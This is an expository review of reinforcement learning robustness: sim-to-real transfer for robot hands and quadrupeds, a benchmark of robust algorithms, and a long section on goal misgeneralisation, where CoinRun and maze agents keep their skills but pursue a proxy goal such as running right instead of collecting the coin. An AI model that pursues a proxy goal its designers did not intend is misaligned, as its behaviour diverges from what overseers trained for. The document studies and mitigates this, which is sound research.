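Tests in simulation gave good evidence that the policy adapted while it worked. Averaged over 10,000 trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later flips took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the time per flip rose and then fell again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but performance never fully recovered. A second network could also predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or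 smaller than average, with more than 80% accuracy.

### When randomisation was not enough

Randomisation cannot represent an effect that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the camera in the puck example shows each position one push late, and the simulator ignores this delay. The rule k = 0.6 brings the puck closer with every push on both simulated tables. On the real smooth table, the policy responds to an outdated distance, so

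xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.2 · xₜ₋₁.

The puck then swings back and forth across the target, and the swings grow by about 10% with each push. Training on more tables between rough and smooth would not reveal the problem. If the smoother training table let the puck slide 4 cm per unit instead of 2, k would fall to 0.29. That rule happens to work on the real table despite the delay, but on a rough one each push would leave the puck 71% as far from the target as before.

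In the original simulator for the Minitaur robot, motor commands took effect immediately and sensor readings arrived without delay, while the real control loop lagged by 15 to 19 milliseconds. The simulated motors also stayed stable at settings that would make real ones oscillate. The robot fell as soon as it ran the first policy trained in this simulator.

Tan and colleagues then compared three ways of training the robot to trot. They trained 100 controllers with each method, selected the three with the best simulated scores, and ran each selected controller on the robot three times. Controllers trained in the original simulator performed poorly on the robot, with or without random pushes during training. Only those trained with random pushes in a corrected simulator, which had a realistic motor model and the measured delay, did about as well on the robot as in simulation.

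This tests random pushes rather than random parameters, but Tan and colleagues found the two had similar effects and reported them together. Randomisation helped once they had corrected the simulator. With both changes and only four body-tilt readings as input, the controllers stayed upright for the full six seconds in all nine runs. Adding eight motor angles as inputs improved results in simulation but worsened them on the robot. Tan and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift, because with more inputs the robot is less likely to encounter a combination similar to those in training.

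Randomisation also lowered the average score across a range of simulated conditions, but made the scores less variable. The team therefore advises randomising only where necessary.

ANYmal, a four-legged robot, has springs in its joints that make its motors much harder to describe with equations. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced the motor equations with a small neural network that predicts each joint's torque from recent velocities and position errors. Because the robot has 12 identical motors, less than four minutes of recorded movement provided more than a million examples.

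The researchers trained the policies in a simulator that combined this network with rigid-body physics, using 30 versions of the robot's body with masses that varied by up to 15%. On the robot, one policy ran at 1.5 metres per second, compared with the previous record of 1.2. Another got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested, after the researchers relaxed a limit on joint speed.

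For comparison, they also trained policies with idealised motors and with hand-built motor equations that they had tuned for more than a week. Training used the same variation in the body, including its masses, but this did not make up for the wrong motor models, and both policies fell before completing a step.

A learned motor model can suffer from covariate shift too. One such model was trained on data from a simple controller that moved the feet in sine waves, and its average error rose from 0.74 to 0.97 newton-metres on movements produced by the trained policies. Some of the increase may be because those movements were harder to predict, since the idealised model's error rose even more, from 3.55 to 5.74 newton-metres. More recent work on motor models includes *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026).

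### From small quadrupeds to humanoids

Training did not specify what the Rubik's Cube policy should remember. He and Xu describe a more explicit approach from 2021, rapid motor adaptation, tested on the Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot. The simulator provides the true physical conditions during training, so a separate network can learn to estimate a compact summary of them from the robot's recent states. On hardware, this network updates its estimate within a fraction of a second, and the walking policy uses the estimate to adjust the robot's movements.

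In 2023, a drone trained by reinforcement learning beat human world champions in races. Its developers used recordings of real flights to measure how the drone's motion differed from the simulator's predictions, then added these differences to the simulator as corrections. Such corrections are useful when small errors matter, as they do near the limits of the hardware, but they are reliable only under conditions similar to those of the recorded flights.

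Researchers have since applied all three strategies to humanoid robots. In 2024, a policy trained in randomised simulation enabled the humanoid Digit to walk outdoors and adjusted to disturbances using its history of observations and actions. ASAP, from 2025, corrects the simulator by learning from real runs of a Unitree G1 humanoid how to modify the actions in simulation so that the simulated robot moves like the real one. It then continues training the policy in the corrected simulator.

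Another 2025 project extended randomisation to the robot's body. It trained walking policies on about 1,000 simulated bodies, and the policies worked without further training on two real robots not included in training, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1. Performance on new bodies improved as the number of training bodies grew.

Some of the most publicised and least verifiable claims are about humanoids. He and Xu note that the developers of several prominent systems from 2025 and 2026 have published only model cards, short descriptions of a model and its intended uses. Readers cannot tell from these how much of a robot's performance is due to simulation, real-world data or adaptation during use.

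### Widening, correcting or adapting

Most successful projects combined at least two of the three strategies.

| Robot | Widened training | Corrected simulator | Adapted during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 2017 | 95 parameters | little calibration | recurrent memory |
| Minitaur, 2018 | ten parameters and random pushes | motor model and delay | no |
| ANYmal, 2019 | 30 versions of the body | learned motor model | short history of joint readings |
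| Hand, 2019 | automatic ranges | tendons and calibration | recurrent memory |

Widening the training distribution requires no data from the robot, so it is useful for quantities that are hard to measure or that change from day to day, such as battery voltage and floor friction. It makes training slower and behaviour more cautious, and it fails when no setting of the simulator resembles the real machine.

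Correcting the simulator removes a known error without making the policy more cautious. But it requires measurements from the real robot, which can become outdated as parts wear or are replaced. ANYmal's policies kept working for more than three months, even though the robot's weight changed by about 2 kg and it received a new drive with a spring three times as stiff.

A policy that adapts during use can handle unmeasured changes, but only after it has acted and observed the result. In the simulated tests of the Rubik's Cube policy, failures were most common during the first few flips, before the policy had much information about the cube. Adaptation comes too late if the first mistake is fatal, and it also depends on the variation in training. A policy trained only with immediate responses to its actions may respond to a delay as if it were high friction and push harder.

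When a simulator is available but real data are scarce, He and Xu suggest, as a default, correcting what can be measured, randomising the remaining uncertainty and letting the policy adapt from its history. They caution that finding out how much each strategy contributes would require experiments that change one at a time.

### How strong the evidence is

He and Xu also graded one central claim from each of 185 papers in their review. They checked whether the paper compared conditions that differed only in what was transferred, such as policies trained with and without randomisation. The comparison met this standard in 145 papers, but only 15 of those also reported both the number of trials or training runs and a measure of spread. Of the 43 claims about moving from simulation to reality, 34 had a comparison that met the standard, and 3 of those also came with both statistics.

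The graders found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims. A replication counted only if a group sharing no author with the original paper repeated the specific comparison under closely similar conditions. One person did most of the grading, the papers were not a random sample, and the graded set ended in July 2026. The percentages therefore do not describe the whole field, and replications may exist elsewhere.

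The largest differences between the robots above are therefore credible within the laboratories that measured them, but the exact success rates are not. A robot that solved the full scramble in 2 of 10 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, at 95% confidence. With cameras alone, it failed all 10 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as 31%, so these trials do not establish that the sensors improved the rate of full solutions. On the puck task, the difference between 0 successes in 10 trials and 25 in 28 for the recurrent policy with randomisation is very unlikely to be due to chance.

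Repeated trials of one policy also don't measure how much performance varies by chance between training runs. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of randomisations. The Minitaur results are for the best three of 100 controllers, and a typical one might do worse.

When OpenAI retested the same policy in the same laboratory after changes to the robot and its setup, performance fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0. Another laboratory's hand could easily differ by as much, which is why replication on other hardware matters. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk et al., 2021) reproduced the hand's training in a different simulator. This supports the learning method but does not test whether the policy would work on another real hand.

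## Robust and standard algorithms compared on one test bench

The robot results in the previous section came from laboratories with different tasks and hardware, so they don't show which training method is the most robust. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 robust and 6 standard learning algorithms under one set of simulated changes.

### The main test

The researchers trained each algorithm in its usual way, then froze the policy and ran it under changed conditions. They used five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition. The tasks included walking, reaching, opening a door, driving and landing a spacecraft. Half of the 220 conditions were for online algorithms, which train in the simulator, and half were for offline ones.

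Rewards differ between tasks, so the researchers converted each average return R to a common scale:

score = 100 · (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, R_min is a random policy's return (−20) and R_max is an expert's (3,234). A return of 1,607 therefore scores 50.

The conditions had four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level changed gravity, the body or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. Of the 220 conditions, 212 changed the physics and the other eight interfered with the policy's actions. None changed what the policy observed, although several of the algorithms are designed to handle such changes. A smaller test, described below, covered changes in observations.

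### Pushes and false readings

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a second policy, the adversary, to push the robot with a limited force, such as 5 newtons on Hopper's foot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, so it learns to push in the ways that most reduce the robot's reward. The two policies take turns learning.

Training the robot and the adversary in turns can prevent them from settling. Suppose a robot earns 10 if it braces for a push from the correct side, 2 if it braces for the wrong side, and 7 in a neutral stance. The neutral stance has the best worst case. But while the adversary pushes from the left, bracing left earns more, so the robot learns to brace left. The adversary then switches to the right, and the robot follows. The robot never learns the neutral stance because it is never the best response to the current push. Kim and Sreenath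 (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, describe such oscillation as a common weakness of this approach.

In ATLA, the adversary instead changes the policy's observations, within a small limit. If a policy corrects a tilt x with a force of 10x, an error of 0.05 in the reading changes the force by 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a policy that uses a force of 2x. Training against false readings therefore discourages sharp reactions to small differences. A variant, ATLA-SA, also penalises such reactions directly and gives the policy a memory of 100 steps, which helps it detect a persistent sensor error.

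### A worst-case update for neural networks

Another approach needs no second policy. The learner updates the value of each action with the robust Bellman equation. An offline algorithm called RFQI does this with total variation sets. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DR-SAC*, presented at the ICLR conference, did it with KL sets for soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC trains one network, the critic, to estimate Q-values, and another, the actor, to choose actions with high values while keeping its choices varied. DR-SAC trains the critic towards

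r + γ · max over β ≥ 0 of [−β · log E exp(−V(s′)/β) − βδ],

where the average E is over next states s′ in the nominal model and δ is the radius of the set. The bracket is the dual formula from the stock-control case, with β in place of λ.

The formula requires a separate search over β for every recorded state and action. Cui and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the best β for all of them. On a pendulum task, this reduced training time from 260 minutes to 4.7 minutes, while ordinary SAC took 1.7 minutes.

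The average over next states is harder to compute because data from continuous movements almost never contain the same state and action twice. With only one next state, the bracket becomes V(s′) − βδ. Its maximum is V(s′), at β = 0, so the formula no longer protects against the worst case. Suppose an action leads equally often to states worth 0 and 10. With a radius of 0.13, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad state to about 75%, which lowers the average to 2.5. A learner that applies the formula to one recorded transition at a time would get 0 and 10 equally often and learn the ordinary average of 5. DR-SAC therefore uses a variational autoencoder, a network that generates samples resembling its training data, to produce several possible next states for each state and action.

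This doesn't fully connect the theory to the tests. If the simulator's physics is deterministic, each state and action has exactly one next state, and a KL set around that transition distribution contains no other distribution. Any variation among the generated next states then comes from the autoencoder, and a change in gravity leads to a next state that the set doesn't allow. For such tasks, the evidence for DR-SAC is experimental.

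On the lunar landing task, DR-SAC had an average reward of 240 when engine power changed by 20%, while every other algorithm tested fell below 180. With 30% less power, its reward was 9.8 times SAC's. That ratio is not very informative, because rewards on this task can be negative and a ratio becomes very large as the baseline approaches zero. On HalfCheetah, DR-SAC's reward stayed above 6,300 when the damping of the back joints changed by up to 50%, while SAC's fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6%.

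DR-SAC also trained much faster than RFQI, taking 36 minutes instead of 238 on the landing task. Their relative robustness is less certain. In three tasks, Cui and colleagues set both algorithms' radii to the same number, but KL divergence and total variation are on different scales. They also chose DR-SAC's radius by trying several values and keeping the most robust, which is difficult for a designer who doesn't know what will change.

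Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, found that a small fixed radius gave poor protection and a large one made the policy overcautious. Their method starts with a small radius and enlarges it during training. The best β measures how fast the worst-case value falls as the radius grows, so a large β slows the expansion. The method raised average returns under perturbation by 24.1% compared with standard training and with fixed or preset radii. The designer still has to choose the final radius.

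### Smaller gains under larger shifts

RobustRLlib does not include Cui and colleagues' algorithm. Its "DR-SAC" is SAC with domain randomisation. In the main test, robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest shifts and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew.

These differences overstate what the robustness methods added, because some robust algorithms build on unusually strong standard ones. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared robust algorithms with the standard algorithms they build on, where a matching one was available.

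| What the robust method changes | Gain over the average standard algorithm | Gain over its own base algorithm | Algorithms with a matching base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online: the learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Online: the training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Offline: the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Offline: the training data | 7.6 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Offline: adds generated future states | 9.8 | 2.5 | 3 |

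The offline methods that generate future states had the largest gain over the average standard algorithm, but most of that gain came from the base algorithm they share. For the last two rows, the 95% intervals for the gain over the base algorithm include zero. Offline methods may gain less because fixed datasets contain few examples of the changed conditions.

Even the online gains need some caution. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, as in their original publication, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million, so some of their advantage may come from the extra training. On the walking tasks, domain randomisation varied the physics by up to 10%, so only the mildest tests were within its training range.

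### Unexpected strengths and combined shifts

The smaller test ran online and offline algorithms separately on Hopper under 22 conditions, including false readings, disturbed actions, changed physics and delays. Among the online algorithms, SAC with domain randomisation did best under changed physics, which it is designed to handle, and also under delayed actions. ATLA-SA did best with false readings, which it is designed to handle, and also with disturbed actions. The best offline algorithm depended on the kind of shift.

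An algorithm's stated purpose therefore does not reliably predict its strengths. One possible reason is that different faults can have similar effects. A policy that receives a faulty sensor reading outputs the wrong command, much as if its action had been disturbed. Most of this evidence comes from a single simulated robot, so the ranking could differ on other robots.

Chen and colleagues then applied several shifts at once to ATLA-SA and to RORL, the strongest offline method. On both Hopper and Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object, each algorithm's score fell below half its normal level. Changed physics lowered scores the most in both tasks. Delays alone lowered the Hopper score by about two-thirds, because a late correction can make the robot fall. Moving the goal by 25 cm lowered the Pusher score by about a quarter.

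The size of the combined loss partly reflects how extreme the conditions were. The Pusher test was based on Peng and colleagues' arm but varied the masses of the arm's links from 0.03 to 32 times normal, a far wider range than they had used in training.

Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, combines a worst-case value update with more frequent training on simulators in which the policy does badly. Each simulator's weight is proportional to exp(−b · v), where v is the policy's estimated value there. If b = 0.2 and three simulators have values of 10, 10 and 5, the simulator with a value of 5 gets 58% of the weight, compared with 33% under equal weighting.

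The RAPO experiments used a simulated drone that had to move a hanging load along a set path. The changed conditions combined a heavier load, a longer cable and stronger disturbances.

| Method | Tracking error, training conditions | Tracking error, changed conditions | Crashes, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | **7.5 cm** | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
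| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | **9.4 cm** | **0%** |

The tracking errors exclude runs that crashed, which makes the less reliable methods look better than they were. RAPO had no crashes in the 20 episodes that Kim and Sreenath report, but its true crash rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

### When wider training ranges help

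Someone who expects larger shifts might widen the range of training conditions. Hamed, Naik and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (July 2026). They used 18 simulated control tasks and three algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, the last of which plans with a learned model. They trained each algorithm without randomisation and with four ranges of increasing width. Masses varied from 0.85 to 1.15 times normal in the narrowest range and from 0.5 to 1.8 times normal in the widest.

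Randomisation greatly improved SAC on two walking tasks, but wider randomisation ranges lowered performance for several combinations of algorithm and task. No algorithm benefited consistently more than the others. The two widest ranges covered all the shifted test conditions but did not reliably beat narrower ones. When the task was to spin an object with a finger, all three algorithms did well with the narrowest range, even in tests entirely outside that range.

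Training over a wide range of conditions gives the policy less practice in any particular set of them. The study varied mass, damping, motor strength, friction and length. If each varies independently and uniformly over the widest range, only about one simulator in 600 falls within the narrowest range on all five. The policy also has to learn a harder task. Automatic domain randomisation, the method used to train the Rubik's Cube hand, reduces this problem by widening the ranges gradually.

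Hamed and colleagues tested only the best training run for each setting, so their results do not show how a typical run would respond to a wider range.

### Blurred cameras and broken safety limits

Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained an existing model, π0.5, on demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The trained model kept 0.95 of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 0.33 under the strongest image blur. The size of a change in the input is a poor guide to how much it reduces performance, since the blur altered the images by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and had almost no effect.

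These figures measure how closely the arms followed recorded demonstrations. A policy would lose points for inserting the battery by a different route, and it could follow the recording closely but still miss the slot. The figure of 0.33 therefore does not mean the policy succeeded a third as often.

In a separate test of success and safety, a simulated arm had to open a drawer by more than 30 cm while keeping a penalty for straining its joints below a limit of 20 per episode. PPO with domain randomisation opened the drawer in about 99.6% of episodes but exceeded the limit in every one. SPiDR learns with the limit as a constraint and adds a safety penalty where simulators with different physics predict different next states. It had the same success rate and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

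This failure comes more from the objective than from domain randomisation, which only made the policy better at the task it was rewarded for. Training across more conditions would not make the policy stay within a limit that its objective did not include.

### What simulated changes leave out

A simulated test can vary only what the simulator represents, so a good score may not carry over to hardware, as happened with Minitaur and one of OpenAI's hand policies.

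The average score also depends on how the researchers weight the conditions. The main test gives equal weight to each task and to each kind of change within a task. A warehouse robot may face delays every day but never a change in gravity, so the algorithm with the best average may be the wrong choice for it.

Chen and colleagues used measurements from the real two-armed robot to judge how severe their tests were. The robot's delay of 83 milliseconds and its typical command error matched the second of their four levels. The tests therefore included realistic values for those two faults, but the policy's score at that level still came from a simulator.

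## CoinRun agents that reach the wrong goal

The comparisons in the previous section measured how far a policy's score fell when conditions changed. A low score does not show whether the policy has lost its skill or is using it for the wrong purpose. Experiments with the video game CoinRun separated these two failures.

### Unseen levels and a moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can play levels they have not trained on. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond fixed and moving obstacles. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. An attempt ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train agents on some and test them on others. OpenAI's *The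 generalization challenge* reports that even agents trained on 20,000 random mazes did considerably worse on new ones.

New levels from the same program still have the coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable under new conditions but acts as if pursuing something other than the training reward. In recordings from a replication, *coinrun videos*, the agent dodges monsters on its way to the end of the level and then earns no reward before time runs out.

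An agent can get the coin by accident, because the coin often lies on its route. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Greater skill at avoiding lava and monsters could explain the small difference. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on their behavior.

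They then trained a series of agents with different shares of randomly placed coins. Agents missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had random coins, and larger shares helped further. In the replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect them anywhere. A maze task needed more variety. A mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere, and it kept relying on location until the training positions covered quite a large region.

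### Two goals with the same reward

Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and another gives 10 for reaching the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, both give the same reward for every successful attempt. A learning algorithm would make the same updates with either, so more training on these levels cannot teach the agent to prefer the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and shows in general that it can lead to goal misgeneralisation.

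Importance weighting cannot correct for the moved coin, because no training level required the character to turn back for it. If the coin were placed randomly in 2% of training levels and in all levels at deployment, importance weighting would give those training levels a weight of 50.

When the rewards do not distinguish between two goals, the one an agent learns depends on the biases of its network and learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or rewarded more often, but it is hard to predict which features an agent will follow. In one of their tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 runs. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found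 that shape usually mattered more than colour.

The order of training also mattered. Agents still favored features of the first target after a second stage of training with a different target. This is relevant to language models because developers also train them in several stages.

### Lost skill or a different goal

In slides on their work, Langosco and colleagues contrast the moved coin with a change in image contrast, which makes the agent play badly. To tell such failures apart, they compare two explanations of a path τ. One treats the path as an attempt to reach some goal R, and the other treats it as the output of a fixed rule d for choosing actions:

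p_goal(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · prior(R), summed over possible goals

p_rule(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · prior(d), summed over possible rules.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low but p_goal is higher than p_rule on average. In a small grid world, the calculation gave the goal explanation a probability of 99.99% for a policy that reliably walked to where the goal had been in training. The probability was 6.7% for another policy, which had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it requires a prior over possible goals.

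Some failures that researchers describe as goal misgeneralisation don't meet this definition. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a readable decision tree as the policy for a task where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the policy relied on this fixed position. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck, which means it had lost its skill. Inspecting the tree was still useful because it revealed the problem before testing, and a policy retrained on random positions solved the task.

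### A goal or a habit

The CoinRun agent may have learned only to run right and to jump when an obstacle appears, without having any goal. Psychologists face a similar question with animals. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López et al., 2025) describes a habit as a link between a stimulus and a response, formed through long training.

A standard test for distinguishing goal-directed actions from habits reduces the value of the reward. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink and later had free access to that drink before a test. A mouse that presses to get the drink should then press less, while one that presses out of habit should continue. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, add that to establish a habit, researchers need evidence that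 the stimulus controls the response, as well as ruling out a goal.

This test does not transfer directly to a frozen game policy, which has no input indicating that the coin has lost its value. Forcing the agent off its usual route is more informative. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) used a maze in which a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two exits is correct. Once agents had settled on a different route for each colour, they could choose the exit from their location alone and ignore the signal. When patches of ice pushed them from one route to the other, they could no longer choose the correct exit. The agent's own policy created this misleading correlation, whereas the designer created the one in CoinRun.

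Langosco and colleagues also let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right in all 114 cases, so it was not trying to reach the wall. But a goal of moving right and a habit of moving right could both produce this result. A better test would give an agent that had practised detours a level where the path to the right end starts with a long detour to the left. The agent should take the detour if its goal is to reach the end, and get stuck if it only has a habit of running right. The maze agents provide some evidence of this kind, since they found their way to the corner through unfamiliar mazes.

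In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside the network of a simulated mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. They found 11 channels, or grids of internal values, that tracked the position of the cheese. Changing just one of 32,768 values often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze.

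In 200 mazes, they also replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. This changed the most likely move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. These results are good evidence that the network represents a target and uses it to choose a route. However, that target was the cheese, the intended goal, so the network's attraction to the corner could still be a habit.

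Consistent choices are weaker evidence of a goal, because a habit of approaching certain shapes could also produce them. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs not used to fit the scores.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how well a given set of possible goals explains a policy. The set must be restricted, because a reward function can be designed to fit any policy. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. The distinction between the two explanations matters for predicting what an agent will do when something blocks its usual route, but the remedy in training is the same for both: include levels where running right does not collect the coin.

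### Choosing levels by regret

A designer may not know which levels would expose the wrong goal. One way to find them is to look for levels with high regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. For a policy π on a level θ, with expected score V,

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Suppose one policy always runs right. Another heads for the coin but moves a little imprecisely, so it fails in 2% of solvable levels.

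| Level | Share of training | Best possible score | Runs right | Looks for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 89% | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Coin elsewhere | 1% | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Coin walled off | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average score** | | | **0.890** | 0.882 |
| **Worst score** | | | 0 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | | | 1 | **0.02** |

Averaging return across levels favours the policy that runs right over the one that seeks the coin. Worst-case return, the objective used for robust stock control, can't separate the two policies because both score zero when the coin is out of reach. Regret is zero in those levels because no policy could do better, so the policy that runs right has its largest regret in levels where it misses a coin it could have reached.

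*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turned this into two theorems. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, training stops within ε of the best possible result, and the two goals differ in a share α of the training levels. If α is at most ε, maximising the average score can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal wherever the two differ. Minimising the largest regret across levels rules this out. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and on average in any mix of levels.

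The guarantee holds only if the search finds the level with the highest regret, the designer can train on the levels that separate the goals, and the reward is correct on those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, only opening chests earned a reward, but training levels had few keys and many chests, so an agent could learn to collect keys for their own sake. Domain randomisation, which maximises average return, needed levels that separate the goals to make up about 10% of training levels in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task.

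They compared it with two ways of selecting levels. PLR⊥ samples levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and trains only on a stored set with the highest estimates. ACCEL also creates new levels by slightly editing stored ones. In the corner task, both methods avoided the wrong goal when 1% of levels separated the goals. ACCEL with exact regret calculations was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

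Exact regret is usually unavailable because it requires knowing the best possible score. The practical estimate instead uses the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. If the agent has never opened more than one of three chests, one chest counts as the best possible result, so the estimated regret for opening one is zero. In the key task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

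When no training level separated the goals, selection succeeded only if the edits could create such levels. If the designer can produce new levels but not rewards for them, the agent can instead keep learning without rewards. *CoinRun* describes an agent called ACE that did this on test levels and went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

Longer training did not reliably make up for a lack of selection. In the dish task, agents trained with domain randomisation eventually learned the right goal when separating levels made up 0.1% of the total. With smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation did not match what most selection methods achieved in 200 million steps. The thresholds also depend on how the game is encoded in the agent's input. The dish task used six input channels for the dish and one for the cheese. When each had one channel, even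 domain randomisation was fairly robust.

Selecting levels by worst-case return also failed in practice. For most training mixes in the corner task, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The agents did not learn to play any kind of level well.

### When the choice of levels changes the odds

A curriculum, or changing selection of training levels, can cause covariate shift. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. The shift does no harm if the agent can observe everything that matters about the level and the curriculum includes every kind of level the agent will meet in deployment. It can change which policy is best when the agent has to act on the probability of something it cannot observe.

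In their example, an agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit earns a reward in each level, and the agent can't see which. The apple is correct with probability 0.7 and earns 3, while a correct banana earns 10. The expected rewards are

apple: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1

banana: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0.

The agent should always eat the banana. If the curriculum raises the share of apple levels to 90%, the figures become 2.7 and 1.0, and the agent learns to eat the apple.

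Selecting levels by regret creates such distortions. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 in apple levels and none in banana levels, so the curriculum selects apple levels. If the agent then switches to apples, its regret is 10 in banana levels, and the curriculum switches to those. The two regrets are equal only if the agent eats the banana with probability 10/13, or about 77%. Its expected reward under the true odds is then about 2.8 instead of 3.0. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues does not guarantee near-optimal performance here, because the policy cannot observe everything about the level.

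The simplest correction is to have the curriculum set the number of rooms but draw the correct fruit at its true odds. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. In their experiment, the agent trained this way learned to choose the banana and to cross more rooms. PLR⊥ without the correction did worst, as the share of apple levels fluctuated. Domain randomisation used the true odds, but the agent struggled to learn the long route.

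Naive grounding prevents the curriculum from giving extra practice with rare hidden conditions. In a driving task, patches of invisible black ice prevent the car from braking or accelerating. Ice covers about 6% of the track on average, so ordinary training rarely includes very icy tracks. But training mostly on icy tracks could teach the car to drive too slowly in good weather. SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the curriculum choose the ice but corrects what the policy learns from each step.

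1. The curriculum chooses a track, and the car drives on it.
2. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's current state and redraws the ice on the track ahead. The odds depend on the true distribution of ice and on what the car has met so far.
3. The car's action runs in the second simulator, and the policy learns from the reward and next state there.

For example, if 4 of the first 10 track sections were icy, the expected share of icy sections in the rest of the track is (1 + 4)/(16 + 10), or about 19%. The policy therefore trains in situations that icy tracks produce, but learns what comes next according to the true probabilities. In the fruit example, this is the same as naive grounding, because the hidden fact affects only the final reward.

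The researchers tested the policies on Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complex than those in training. The table shows average scores over ten training runs.

| Ice on the track | Domain randomisation | PLR⊥ | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | **618** | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | **393** |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | **195** |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | **−1** |

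SAMPLR did better on icy tracks without losing performance under the true distribution. Surprisingly, uncorrected PLR⊥ exposed the car to less ice than domain randomisation did. Jiang and colleagues suggest this was because scores, and therefore regrets, can be larger on tracks without ice.

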